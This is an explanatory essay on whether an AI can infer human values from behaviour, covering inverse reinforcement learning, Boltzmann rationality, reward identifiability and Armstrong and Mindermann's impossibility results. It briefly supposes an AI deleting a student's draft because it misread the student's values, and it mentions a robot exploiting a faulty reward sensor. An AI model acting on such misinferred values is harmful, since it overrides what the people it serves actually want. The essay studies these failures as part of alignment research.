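# How much cognitive science an AI must assume about humans to learn their values

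## What must an AI assume to read values from behaviour?

Value learning is the project of getting an AI system to infer what people want from evidence, so that nobody has to write it all down as rules. The evidence can be what people do, what they choose when given options, or what they say. None of it shows their values directly, because people plan badly, hold false beliefs and act from habit, so different wants can produce the same behaviour. To infer wants from behaviour, an AI therefore needs some account, however crude, of how a person gets from wanting to doing. That account is a piece of cognitive science, even if the system's designers don't think of it that way.

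*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Perhaps the student wanted to finish on time but underestimated how long the writing would take. Or the student may like last-minute work and care more about the long final nights than about meeting the deadline. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but they call for different help. A warning in the first week that two weeks won't be enough would help a student who underestimates the time, but annoy one who likes the final rush. Shah and colleagues take the second explanation to an extreme, in which an AI convinced that the student valued the long nights might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

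Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take the planning fallacy. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks*, a study of how people predict task length, lists college theses among the tasks where researchers have found biased predictions. But *Self-regulation of time* reports that researchers disagree on whether people mostly underestimate or overestimate, so telling the AI to assume that people underestimate could mislead it. If the student had overestimated the work and still finished late, the natural inference would be that they wanted to finish even later.

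Asking the student is of limited help. In the survey for *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, 79% of students agreed that they could remember how long they had worked on an assignment, but they rarely could. An answer is also behaviour, so the AI has to interpret it like the rest.

### Policies, rewards and planners

Researchers state the problem precisely using a standard model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process. It consists of the situations a person can be in (called states), the actions available in each, the probabilities of what follows each action, and a number for how good each state or action is. For the student, a state might record the days left and the pages written. The actions might be to write or to go out, and a day of writing adds an uncertain number of pages. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything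 that affects what happens next, so the model can ignore how the person got there. In the model, the person aims for a high total over the whole period, so a miserable day of writing can still be the right choice, though later gains usually count for less.

A *reward function* is a numerical description of what a person values. A *policy* specifies what the person would do in each situation, including situations that never come up. The *planner* is whatever turns the person's reward function into their policy, including their biases and limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. A *decomposition* of a policy is any pair of planner and reward function that produces it.

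There are at least two ways to split the student's policy into a goal and a planner. The student may want to finish on time but have a planner that underestimates how long papers take, or may like late nights and have a planner that works perfectly. The false belief about time is part of the planner because it affects how the student pursues a goal, not which goal they have.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a system starts with a reward function and learns a policy that scores well on it. A person's policy π depends on both their reward function and how they plan, but the AI observes only π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward function. IRL researchers still work under this constraint. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning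 with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) study people crossing roads and overtaking cars in simulators, and they start from the point that inferring the reward requires an assumption about how the person plans.

A realistic planner would show *bounded rationality*. Psychologists have long argued that people choose only as well as limited time, memory, attention and computation allow. The student may look only three days ahead, and so ignore the deadline until it is close. People also rely on *heuristics*, rules of thumb such as "allow two weeks for a paper" that replace a full evaluation of the options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that many everyday decision problems are too hard to solve exactly, so some shortcut is unavoidable.

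A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers, whatever the outcome is currently worth to the person. If the student opens their email every time they sit down at the desk, the hundredth time is very little evidence of how much they value email. An observer who counts actions without accounting for habit will badly misjudge that value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) guards against this error by including a separate term for the tendency to repeat past actions. The paper studies language models playing economic games, but the same reason for including the term applies to people, whose repeated actions can also be mistaken for preferences.

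### The Boltzmann formula

Most systems use a much simpler planner than any of these. It goes by the name *Boltzmann rationality*, after a distribution in physics, and it assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For a choice between cake and fruit it gives

P(cake) = exp(β × R(cake)) / [exp(β × R(cake)) + exp(β × R(fruit))]

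where R is the value of each option to the person. In a problem that unfolds over time, the expected total of future reward takes the place of R. The number β is the *rationality parameter*, and it says how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin. As β grows without limit, they always pick the better option. In between they make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close in value, which is the most lifelike thing about the formula.

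There are two common ways to derive the Boltzmann formula. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to the psychologist Luce's choice axiom, which implies that people pick an option with probability proportional to its desirability. Setting desirability equal to the exponential of reward gives the formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), start instead from a "satisficing" person, who accepts falling short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, they take the most random one, on the grounds that it assumes nothing else about the person. This pattern follows the Boltzmann formula, with a lower β for a larger shortfall.

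The second derivation shows that a modeller can arrive at the formula without saying anything about how people think, which makes it attractive but is also a reason one might distrust it. Luce's rule is also known to treat duplicates oddly. Suppose someone picks cake over fruit 73% of the time, and the café then puts out a second, identical slice of cake. The formula now predicts cake about 84% of the time, although nothing about the person or the cake has changed.

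That 73% also shows what choices can and cannot reveal. Turning the formula round gives

R(cake) − R(fruit) = (1/β) × ln[P(cake) / P(fruit)]

and ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. If β = 1, cake is worth about 1 more than fruit. If β = 0.5, it is worth about 2 more. A keen cake-eater who chooses carelessly and a mild one who chooses carefully produce the same record, and ten thousand more lunches would not separate them, because the data fix only the product of β and the gap. (The data also fix only the gap. Adding 100 to the value of both options changes no choice at all.)

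Multiplying every reward by two doesn't change how the person ranks the options, and Armstrong and Mindermann call that sort of ambiguity unproblematic. This is true as long as one β covers everything the person does. But suppose that late at night, when tiredness has halved their β, the student also picks writing over going out 73% of the time. An AI that assumes a single β will conclude that the student cares equally about the cake and the writing. In fact the reward gap for writing is twice as large, so an assistant that trades one against the other will give writing too little weight.

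*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows that the AI can also estimate β, but only up to an unknown scale unless somebody already knows the true gap in value for at least one pair of options. That knowledge has to come from something other than the choices. The paper also shows that an unreliable judge can be more informative than a reliable one. If someone always picks the better option, the AI learns which option is better but not by how much. If they sometimes make mistakes, the AI can infer the size of the gap from how often they do, provided it knows how error-prone the person is.

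None of this accounts for the student's actual mistake, which is underestimating how long every paper will take. Boltzmann errors are random, so a person sometimes chooses the worse option but chooses the better one more often over many choices. The student errs in the same direction each time. An AI that assumes Boltzmann errors will therefore treat each missed deadline as more evidence that the student wanted to miss it, and with more data its inference will become more confident but no more accurate.

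### Copying people and improving on them

An AI that only copies people can skip these assumptions. In imitation learning, a system learns from examples to predict what a person does in each state. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this works without assuming that the actions are good. A faithful copy of the student would allow two weeks and miss the deadline. The system needs no theory of mistakes because the mistakes are part of what it copies.

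Armstrong and Mindermann write that people want a reward function, rather than just a copy of human behaviour, when the AI must outperform humans, work in new surroundings or be open to inspection. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the biggest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, Google Maps researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward function that reproduces today's traffic may still give poor predictions about a new toll or a closed road.

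In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of the problem without the practical obstacles. An AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

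Christiano argued that the AI cannot improve on the person's decisions just by predicting them more accurately. It already has the whole table of what the person would do, so it has no accuracy left to gain, and following the table would only reproduce the person's behaviour. To do better, the AI has to discard some of that behaviour and keep the rest, and it can only decide which to discard by using a model of the person's mistakes. That model, he wrote, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He allowed that a simple error model can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that it would do for designing a city or running a company. He also suspected that a mature cognitive science might show that the question was badly posed.

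An experiment by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) challenges the claim that copying stops at the human level. In *Transcendence*, they trained models to predict the next move in human chess games, using only games by players below a fixed rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. These models nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, whereas plain imitation would play each move as often as the humans did. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting plain imitation can never beat the best player in the data, because it amounts to an average over the players. Always playing the most likely move amounts to a majority vote, which cancels blunders that different players make in different positions.

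This is a real exception, but it still assumes a particular model of mistakes, in which people's errors are scattered. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), states this condition explicitly and adds that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote then reproduces. If most students allow two weeks for a paper that takes five, the majority vote will also be two weeks.

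Inferring a reward function also does not automatically make an AI better than its teachers. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) argues that the usual form of IRL looks for a reward that justifies what the demonstrator did, which ties the result to the demonstrator's performance. The paper's remedy was to rank the demonstrations from worse to better, so that the system could learn what improvement looks like and surpass the best example. This sensible remedy works by adding a judgement about which behaviour was worse, which the demonstrations alone did not contain.

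### Three places to put the assumption

Three methods of learning values differ mainly in where they make their assumptions about people. In IRL the assumptions are explicit, because a researcher writes down a planner, usually the Boltzmann one, and solves for the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, starts from people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use those judgements to fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good an output is, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. RLHF makes its assumptions in the fitting step, which typically uses the Boltzmann formula again, and in the premise that the preferences people express reflect what they intend. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) questions that premise. The third method, *persona inference*, is a language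 model's guess, from text, at what sort of person is speaking and what they want. If someone types that their thesis is due on Friday and that they have two pages, they haven't demonstrated a behaviour or compared any outputs, yet the model may well answer as though to a worried student who wants to finish. It learned its assumptions about students and deadlines from human writing, without an engineer choosing a value of β.

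## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person values?

Even if a person never makes a mistake, an observer can't tell which reward function they have, because many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the earliest papers on IRL. They proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the AI an answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that the answer is right.

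### What stays open when the person is rational

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what a rational person does in any environment, so this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) removes it by scaling every reward function to run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

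A reward function that gives every state the same number is a harder case. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who values nothing in particular, so no experiment can rule this reward function out. Amin and Singh set the case aside by requiring an algorithm to find the right reward only when the person wants something. The Boltzmann formula also excludes it, but only by assuming a particular planner, under which a person with equal rewards would choose at random. Someone who takes cake every day plainly doesn't.

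Behaviour also leaves open when the reward arrives. Suppose that the student with the deadline cares only about the finished paper, which is worth 10. Now imagine a student who gets 5 from reaching the halfway point and 5 more from finishing, but loses 5 if the deadline passes with the draft half done. Both students end up with 10 for a finished paper and 0 for a missed deadline, whatever route they take, so both make the same choices. An observer can't tell whether the student enjoys making progress. The general recipe for such changes is *potential-based shaping*:

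R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and γ the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Φ, the potential, can assign any number to each state. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 5 for a half-finished draft and 0 for every other state. Over a whole path, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, which the person can't change.

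*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits the recipe to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues and shows how much freedom it leaves. It assumes a person who chooses by a Boltzmann-like rule that the observer knows exactly. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The observer can therefore set 100 numbers at will, one per state. Recent work has not removed this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents it as the basic result on what behaviour can identify, however rich the data, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions.

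Whether shaping does harm depends on how the AI records the reward. If it records a reward for each move from one state to the next, the shaped version ranks plans correctly in any environment with the same discount. If it records one number for each state and action, that number averages over the possible next states, using their probabilities in the environment where the AI observed behaviour. In an environment with different probabilities, the potentials no longer cancel, so the shaped reward can rank plans incorrectly.

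A related and sometimes worse problem is that behaviour in one environment may not reveal how much a person would value the same action in another. Suppose that someone cycles to work in a town where half the days are wet, and that their behaviour shows an average reward of 2 for cycling. They may get 2 in any weather, or 10 on dry days and −6 on wet ones. Both give the same average in the town, but if the person moves somewhere with constant rain, an AI that assumed 2 in any weather might send them out cycling every morning when the true reward is −6. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that when rewards can depend on what happens next, behaviour from one environment may place no limit on the expected reward of an action once the odds of its outcomes change.

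### Watching in more places

Watching a person in more environments can help distinguish between explanations of their behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. An observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the observer learns that y has value and roughly how much.

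In simulations on 10-by-10 mazes, where the best square was worth 10, the best estimate from a single maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. An experimenter with complete control over the environment can do far better. In each state, the experimenter lets the agent stay put or accept a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

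Cao and colleagues prove that, when people choose in a Boltzmann-like way, observing them in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine their reward up to a constant. Observing two people with the same rewards but different patience can also be enough. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward learned from varied environments can carry over to new ones even when part of it stays undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour also remove the shaping ambiguity, provided that people make those comparisons by the Boltzmann formula. For example, one could ask the student to compare an evening that ends with half a draft with one that ends with nothing.

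### When the planner is unknown

All these remedies rely on knowing how the person plans. The maze experiment reveals the value of y only because a rational agent wouldn't settle for a worthless square. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and find a third kind of ambiguity, alongside the harmless rescalings and the gaps that more environments can fill. Their Theorem 1 runs as follows:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

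To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. They add that any planner able to produce π does so for at least one reward function, which is true by definition. So even a complete record of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce that behaviour.

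Observing a person in more environments does not help identify their values, because a policy already covers every situation. If the observer wants to move the walls of a maze, the position of the walls can be part of the state, and the policy then includes what the person would do in every maze. A person who hates x and plans perfectly to get as much of it as possible makes the same moves in every maze as someone who loves x and plans perfectly to get it.

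The same thing happens with a person who always takes cake over fruit. This table adapts three of Armstrong and Mindermann's decompositions.

| Explanation | How the person chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What an AI would do for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Serve cake |
| Perfect anti-optimiser who hates cake | Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Serve fruit and keep cake out of reach |
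| Rule-follower who values nothing | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |

The rule-follower's rewards of zero are arbitrary, because a planner that ignores rewards would choose the same lunches if fruit had a reward of 1,000. This argument is the entire proof of Theorem 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann call all three decompositions *degenerate* because they reproduce the policy but don't sensibly explain what the person values. The cake-lover is the natural interpretation of one lunch, but applied to a whole life, it implies that every action was exactly what the person wanted, so the student must have wanted to miss the deadline.

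In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong argues that observing the brain's wiring as well as a person's behaviour still doesn't reveal what that person values. The post describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Armstrong finds three natural readings of the switch, even when the machine's full program is known. It may override what the machine wants, release it from a constraint, or change what it enjoys.

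The example is persuasive for a machine with almost nothing inside it, but less so for people, because two people with the same policy can have different brains and Theorem 1 covers only the policy. Brain data might well show that the student expected to finish in two weeks. Since the recording has no labels, somebody would still have to decide which brain activity counts as expecting and which as wanting.

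### What the ambiguity could cost

An AI that is unsure what someone wants might try to play safe, and there is a limit to how well this can work. The *regret* of the AI's own policy is the shortfall between the reward it obtains for the person and the most it could have obtained. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a bound that Armstrong and Mindermann carry over to this problem. Whatever policy π the AI follows,

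max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. For example, suppose an AI serves a person ten lunches, each either cake or fruit. One of the two is worth 1 to the person and the other 0, but the AI doesn't know which. If it serves cake k times, its regret is 10 − k if the person prefers cake and k if they prefer fruit. The larger of these is always at least 5, which is half the maximum possible regret of 10.

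Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a robot receives a reward signal that may be faulty. In their example, standing in the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot can't tell which reading is false, the maximum one for standing in the shower or the modest one for baking cakes. The proof pairs every possible true reward with its opposite (1 minus the reward) and a fault that produces the same readings. Whatever the robot does, its total rewards under the two add up to the number of steps, so doing well under one means doing badly under the other.

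In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the planner replaces the fault. One referee for NIPS 2018, which published their paper, thought that this transfer had taken little work and advised them to emphasise it less. The referee was probably right that the transfer was not very novel.

The bound also concerns only the worst case. The safest menu by that standard is five lunches of cake and five of fruit, even for someone who has never chosen fruit. Nobody would serve that menu, because people don't think the two explanations are equally likely.

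### What a prior has to supply

To turn behaviour into probabilities, the AI needs to know how likely a policy would be if the person had a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann write this likelihood as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The term P(π | R, p) is easy: it is 1 if that planner turns R into π, and 0 if not. The prior P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation, is the missing piece, and without it the likelihood is undefined.

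Suppose an AI sees a person take cake over fruit at every lunch. It assigns a 90% probability to the person being a rational planner, 1% to an anti-optimiser and 9% to a rule-follower who always takes cake. If the person prefers cake, all but the anti-optimiser would take it, so the probability of seeing only cake is 0.99. If the person prefers fruit, only the anti-optimiser and the rule-follower would take cake, so the probability is 0.10. Starting from even odds, the AI becomes about 91% confident that the person prefers cake. If the 90% and the 1% were swapped, it would become about 91% confident that the person prefers fruit. Seeing the person take cake at a thousand more lunches wouldn't change either figure, because every remaining combination of planner and preference leads to cake every time.

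To set the prior, a contributor to *reward learning summary*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggested scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn if given a random reward function, with simpler functions more likely. Planners with higher scores would get more weight. An anti-optimiser would score terribly, so the cake-hater hypothesis would get almost no weight. The contributor called this an evolutionary prior, reasoning that planners which usually succeed are more likely to exist. The idea is sensible, but evolution favoured people who left descendants, which is different from getting what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann make that objection to a related proposal, which would explain biases as good solutions to ancestral problems.

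### Hume, Davidson and Lewis

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further assumption. They use the term *normative assumption* for an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. The parallel with Hume is loose, because the claim that a student wants to finish a paper is about how things are, and one can make it without holding that anybody ought to finish papers. Hume's point applies when the AI calls the missed deadline a mistake, because this means that the student ought, by their own standards, to have started earlier.

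Philosophers of mind have studied a more closely related problem called *radical interpretation*, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis made famous. An interpreter knows every physical fact about a person and must work out what that person believes and wants. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) describes Lewis's version, in which the interpreter can inspect the surroundings, evolutionary ancestry and hypothetical behaviour of a man named Karl. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, the interpreter has many facts but no direct access to Karl's mind.

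Under the *principle of charity*, the classic solution, the interpreter favours readings that make the person mostly reasonable. According to Elliott, Lewis held that in everyday psychology we credit people with a "modicum of rationality" in what they do, believe and want, so Karl need not be an ideal decision-maker. Some of Lewis's principles require Karl's beliefs and desires to fit his behaviour and evidence. Others, the principles of humanity, favour the kinds of beliefs and desires that a human might plausibly have. If we read someone as an anti-optimiser who has spent years arranging to eat a food he hates, the desires we attribute to him fit his behaviour badly.

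Lewis's reasoning would also change how one reads Theorem 1. Armstrong and Mindermann treat rationality as an extra assumption that the observer brings to the facts. For Lewis, it is part of what "want" means, so a man who always acts against his desires is hardly a possible case. If that's right, the cake-hater example misuses the word "want".

This is less useful to an engineer than to a philosopher. Lewis compared everyday psychology to grammar, whose rules people follow without being able to state them, but a machine needs those rules or some substitute. He also accepted that everyday psychology often has no definite answer in unusual cases, which is where an AI acting in new surroundings would most need one.

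### Is the theorem trivial?

A sceptic can fairly say that Theorem 1 holds only because it allows any function from reward functions to policies, however absurd, to count as a planner. A commenter on Armstrong's post made this point by describing a trip to the kitchen, where they picked up a knife and made a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves. An anti-rational reading implies that they wanted to stab themselves. The commenter argued that one ordinary morning is enough to rule out such readings, and that there are many natural assumptions of this kind.

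Armstrong agreed that any one bad reading is easy to reject, but replied that a vast number of others remain, and that excluding enough of them amounts to specifying the right answer by hand. The commenter thought this too pessimistic because one test can rule out many readings at once, which seems fair. But the sandwich alone ruled out none, because an anti-optimiser who wanted to be stabbed would have made it too. The commenter ruled out the anti-rational reading by using prior knowledge that people don't want to stab themselves.

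Another suggestion in the same discussion was to look for trades that leave a person worse off. For example, someone swaps an A and an E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A, ending up one E poorer. Later they give up an A for ten Es, which suggests that they value Es. As the contributor acknowledged, the first three trades are a mistake only if the person gets nothing out of trading itself. Some people enjoy trading, so behaviour alone doesn't show whether they made a mistake.

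Natural assumptions about people are also hard to state safely. A participant in one online discussion asked what an AI should conclude if human actions, through effects nobody understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people are good at getting what they want would infer that they want that future. In another online discussion, *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, someone proposed assuming that human values are simple and that people fulfil them well. The reply was that the AI would then infer the wrong values, because the simplest option is that people have no preferences.

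Everitt and colleagues had already conceded that their bound "is not surprising", because they had allowed every possible fault. They then capped the number of faulty states, assumed that designers knew some of the others to be sound, and made the environment forgiving. Even so, Bayesian agents could suffer close to the maximum regret.

The sceptic is therefore right that the theorem depends on absurd planners, but removing them doesn't solve the problem. Without the cake-hater and the rule-follower in the table, the student's late paper is just as puzzling, because both explanations of the missed deadline describe ordinary people.

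## Does choosing the simplest explanation settle the matter?

Any set of measurements fits endless theories, including one in which gravity stops next Tuesday. Scientists don't take that theory seriously because it has an extra clause that isn't needed to explain the data. This preference for the simplest theory that fits the data is called Occam's razor. An AI could apply it to people by giving simpler decompositions more weight, and with luck the cake-hater and the rule-follower would drop out without anyone excluding them by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. Theorem 1 was a preliminary to their main result, which is about simplicity.

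### Why simplicity helps with prediction

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million nines in a row have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than one that lists them. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis an initial weight of about 2^−K, where K is its complexity, so every extra bit halves the weight.

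A simplicity prior usually lets a learner choose between patterns that fit the data equally well. "No free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over every possible pattern, no way of learning beats any other. Suppose someone has eaten cake at each of their last hundred lunches. "Always cake" fits, but so does "a hundred cakes, then fruit", and without further assumptions neither is a better prediction for tomorrow. A program that switches to fruit has to specify when, which takes about 7 bits, so the simplicity prior favours "always cake" by roughly 100 to 1.

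In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that averages over all computable patterns with weights of this kind. Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that this average has a strong guarantee. If a rival predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down, the average will never fall more than 1,000 bits behind it in total, however long the data run on. Sterkenburg criticizes the idea that this gives Occam's razor a foundation, and shows that no method a computer can run has the full guarantee. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the author says they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and asks whether choosing such hypotheses leads to good decisions.

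For prediction, the details of the prior soon stop mattering. Switching to another programming language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and enough data will outweigh that. But data never shift the odds between two decompositions of the same policy, so if the prior favors one by 20 bits, or about a million to one, those odds are permanent.

### The simplest explanations include bad ones

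Armstrong and Mindermann start from three degenerate pairs for any policy π, which are general versions of the rule-follower, the cake-lover and the cake-hater. The first pairs the *indifferent planner* p_π, from the proof of Theorem 1, with a reward of 0 everywhere. The second uses the *greedy planner* p_g, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It reproduces π when paired with R_π, the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person would do in each state and 0 to everything else. Reversing both signs gives the third pair, an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the person would do.

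A short program can build these pairs from any pair (p, R) that fits the policy. It runs p on R, which produces π, and then wraps π up in one of the ways just described. Armstrong and Mindermann break the work into six basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or attaching a reward of 0, and combine them into four conversions:

(p, R) → (p_π, 0)

(p, R) → (p_g, R_π)

(p, R) → (−p_g, −R_π)

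(p, R) → (−p, −R)

Here −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R.

They call a programming language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair. They need this kind of condition because anyone can rig a language so that the sensible pair is the one-character program "0" and every other pair is enormously long. There is no agreed definition of an unrigged language, so they ask only that c be intuitively small. This is easy to accept because, in most ordinary languages, finding the best action takes only a loop and a comparison.

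Proposition 7 follows almost at once. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the student's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and c is 200. Converting that pair yields all three degenerate pairs, each taking at most 1,000,200 bits, so they are all within 200 bits of the minimum.

Proposition 8 covers the last conversion, which reverses the signs of both planner and reward. If the sensible pair takes 1,500,000 bits to describe, the reversed pair takes at most 200 bits more or fewer, because the same reversal turns each pair into the other. So simplicity hardly distinguishes what the student wants from its exact opposite.

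Both propositions are proved, given a c-reasonable language, but neither shows that a degenerate pair is simpler than the sensible one. A simplicity prior turns a gap of 200 bits, even out of a million, into odds of 2^200 to 1. If the sensible pair were the shortest, the prior could still pick it out from the three degenerate pairs with near certainty.

### Is the sensible explanation complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add Conjecture 9, that the sensible pair (sensible meaning compatible with human judgements about rationality) is not close to the minimum. They don't try to prove it, since a formal definition of "sensible" would probably already solve the problem. Their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

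One concerns how much detail the sensible pair must include. In a well-known study of *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The sensible pair must specify not only that anchoring exists, but how strong it is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must do the same for every other bias in every situation. The ease with which people spot each other's mistakes doesn't show that this job is simple, because people also find social skills easy, and those are very hard to program.

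Another argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition would therefore contain information that is not in the policy, about the culture and history of whoever drew it up. These findings are good evidence that people use more than behaviour to judge rationality, but weaker evidence that the right decomposition is complex, because people can also disagree about simple things.

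Armstrong's *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* uses an auction to illustrate the point about information. A bidder offers €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. Each bid goes up by €10 if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60, and down by €10 if the number was 0. The auctioneer describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour". Armstrong lists six explanations that each fit these bids exactly.

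| Biases in the planner | What the bidder values |
|---|---|
| None | Milk chocolate, and naming a price close to the last number heard |
| Anchoring | Milk chocolate |
| Swayed by pleasant words | Dark chocolate, and naming a price close to the last number heard |
| Anchoring, and swayed by pleasant words | Dark chocolate |
| None | Dark chocolate, pleasant descriptions, and naming a price close to the last number heard |
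| Anchoring | Dark chocolate and pleasant descriptions |

Picking the true explanation from the six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain. One could run more experiments, such as letting the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys echoing numbers should ask for 0 and get the chocolate cheaply, while someone who knows that anchoring distorts their bids should ask for a number near their real valuation. Armstrong replies that one can always make the bias-free explanation fit the results by adding another odd pleasure to the list. The expanded explanation looks contrived only to an observer who already assumes that people want money and regard the announced number as irrelevant.

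In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong generalises this by arguing that preferences and biases together contain more information than the whole policy, so the AI needs an outside source for the extra information. A commenter doubted this because behaviour contains a great deal of information. Armstrong answered that "people are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any account that includes biases. Proposition 7 establishes less than this, showing that the fully rational account is close to the minimum complexity but not that the account with biases is any further from it.

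### The comparison with physics

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a similar argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists want to split the history of the universe, E, into laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate splits exist here too. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the only law "then E happens", or the initial conditions could be all of E, with laws that do nothing. A short program can build either split from the true laws and conditions. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have searched for a long time without finding all of them.

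Kokotajlo's sharper objection was to Conjecture 9. Suppose the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. The program for the rule-follower has to contain the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy is then to run the sensible planner on the sensible reward. The rule-follower is therefore the sensible explanation plus some extra code, so an AI that tries programs in order of length will come to the sensible one first. Proposition 7 is consistent with this. The detail of anchoring doesn't count against the objection either, because the anchoring is present in the bids, and any program that generates the bids has to reproduce it.

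Armstrong replied that the degenerate pairs contain no real information about bias. For any pair, one can calculate how far the person falls short in each situation, judged by the pair's own reward. This shortfall is 0 everywhere for the rule-follower and the greedy planner, and the same constant everywhere for the anti-greedy planner. For the sensible pair it is a huge, irregular table, so a program for that pair must contain enough information to produce both the policy and the table. Armstrong compared this to two zip files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. He argued that the second file must be bigger, provided the extra picture is at least slightly independent of the first.

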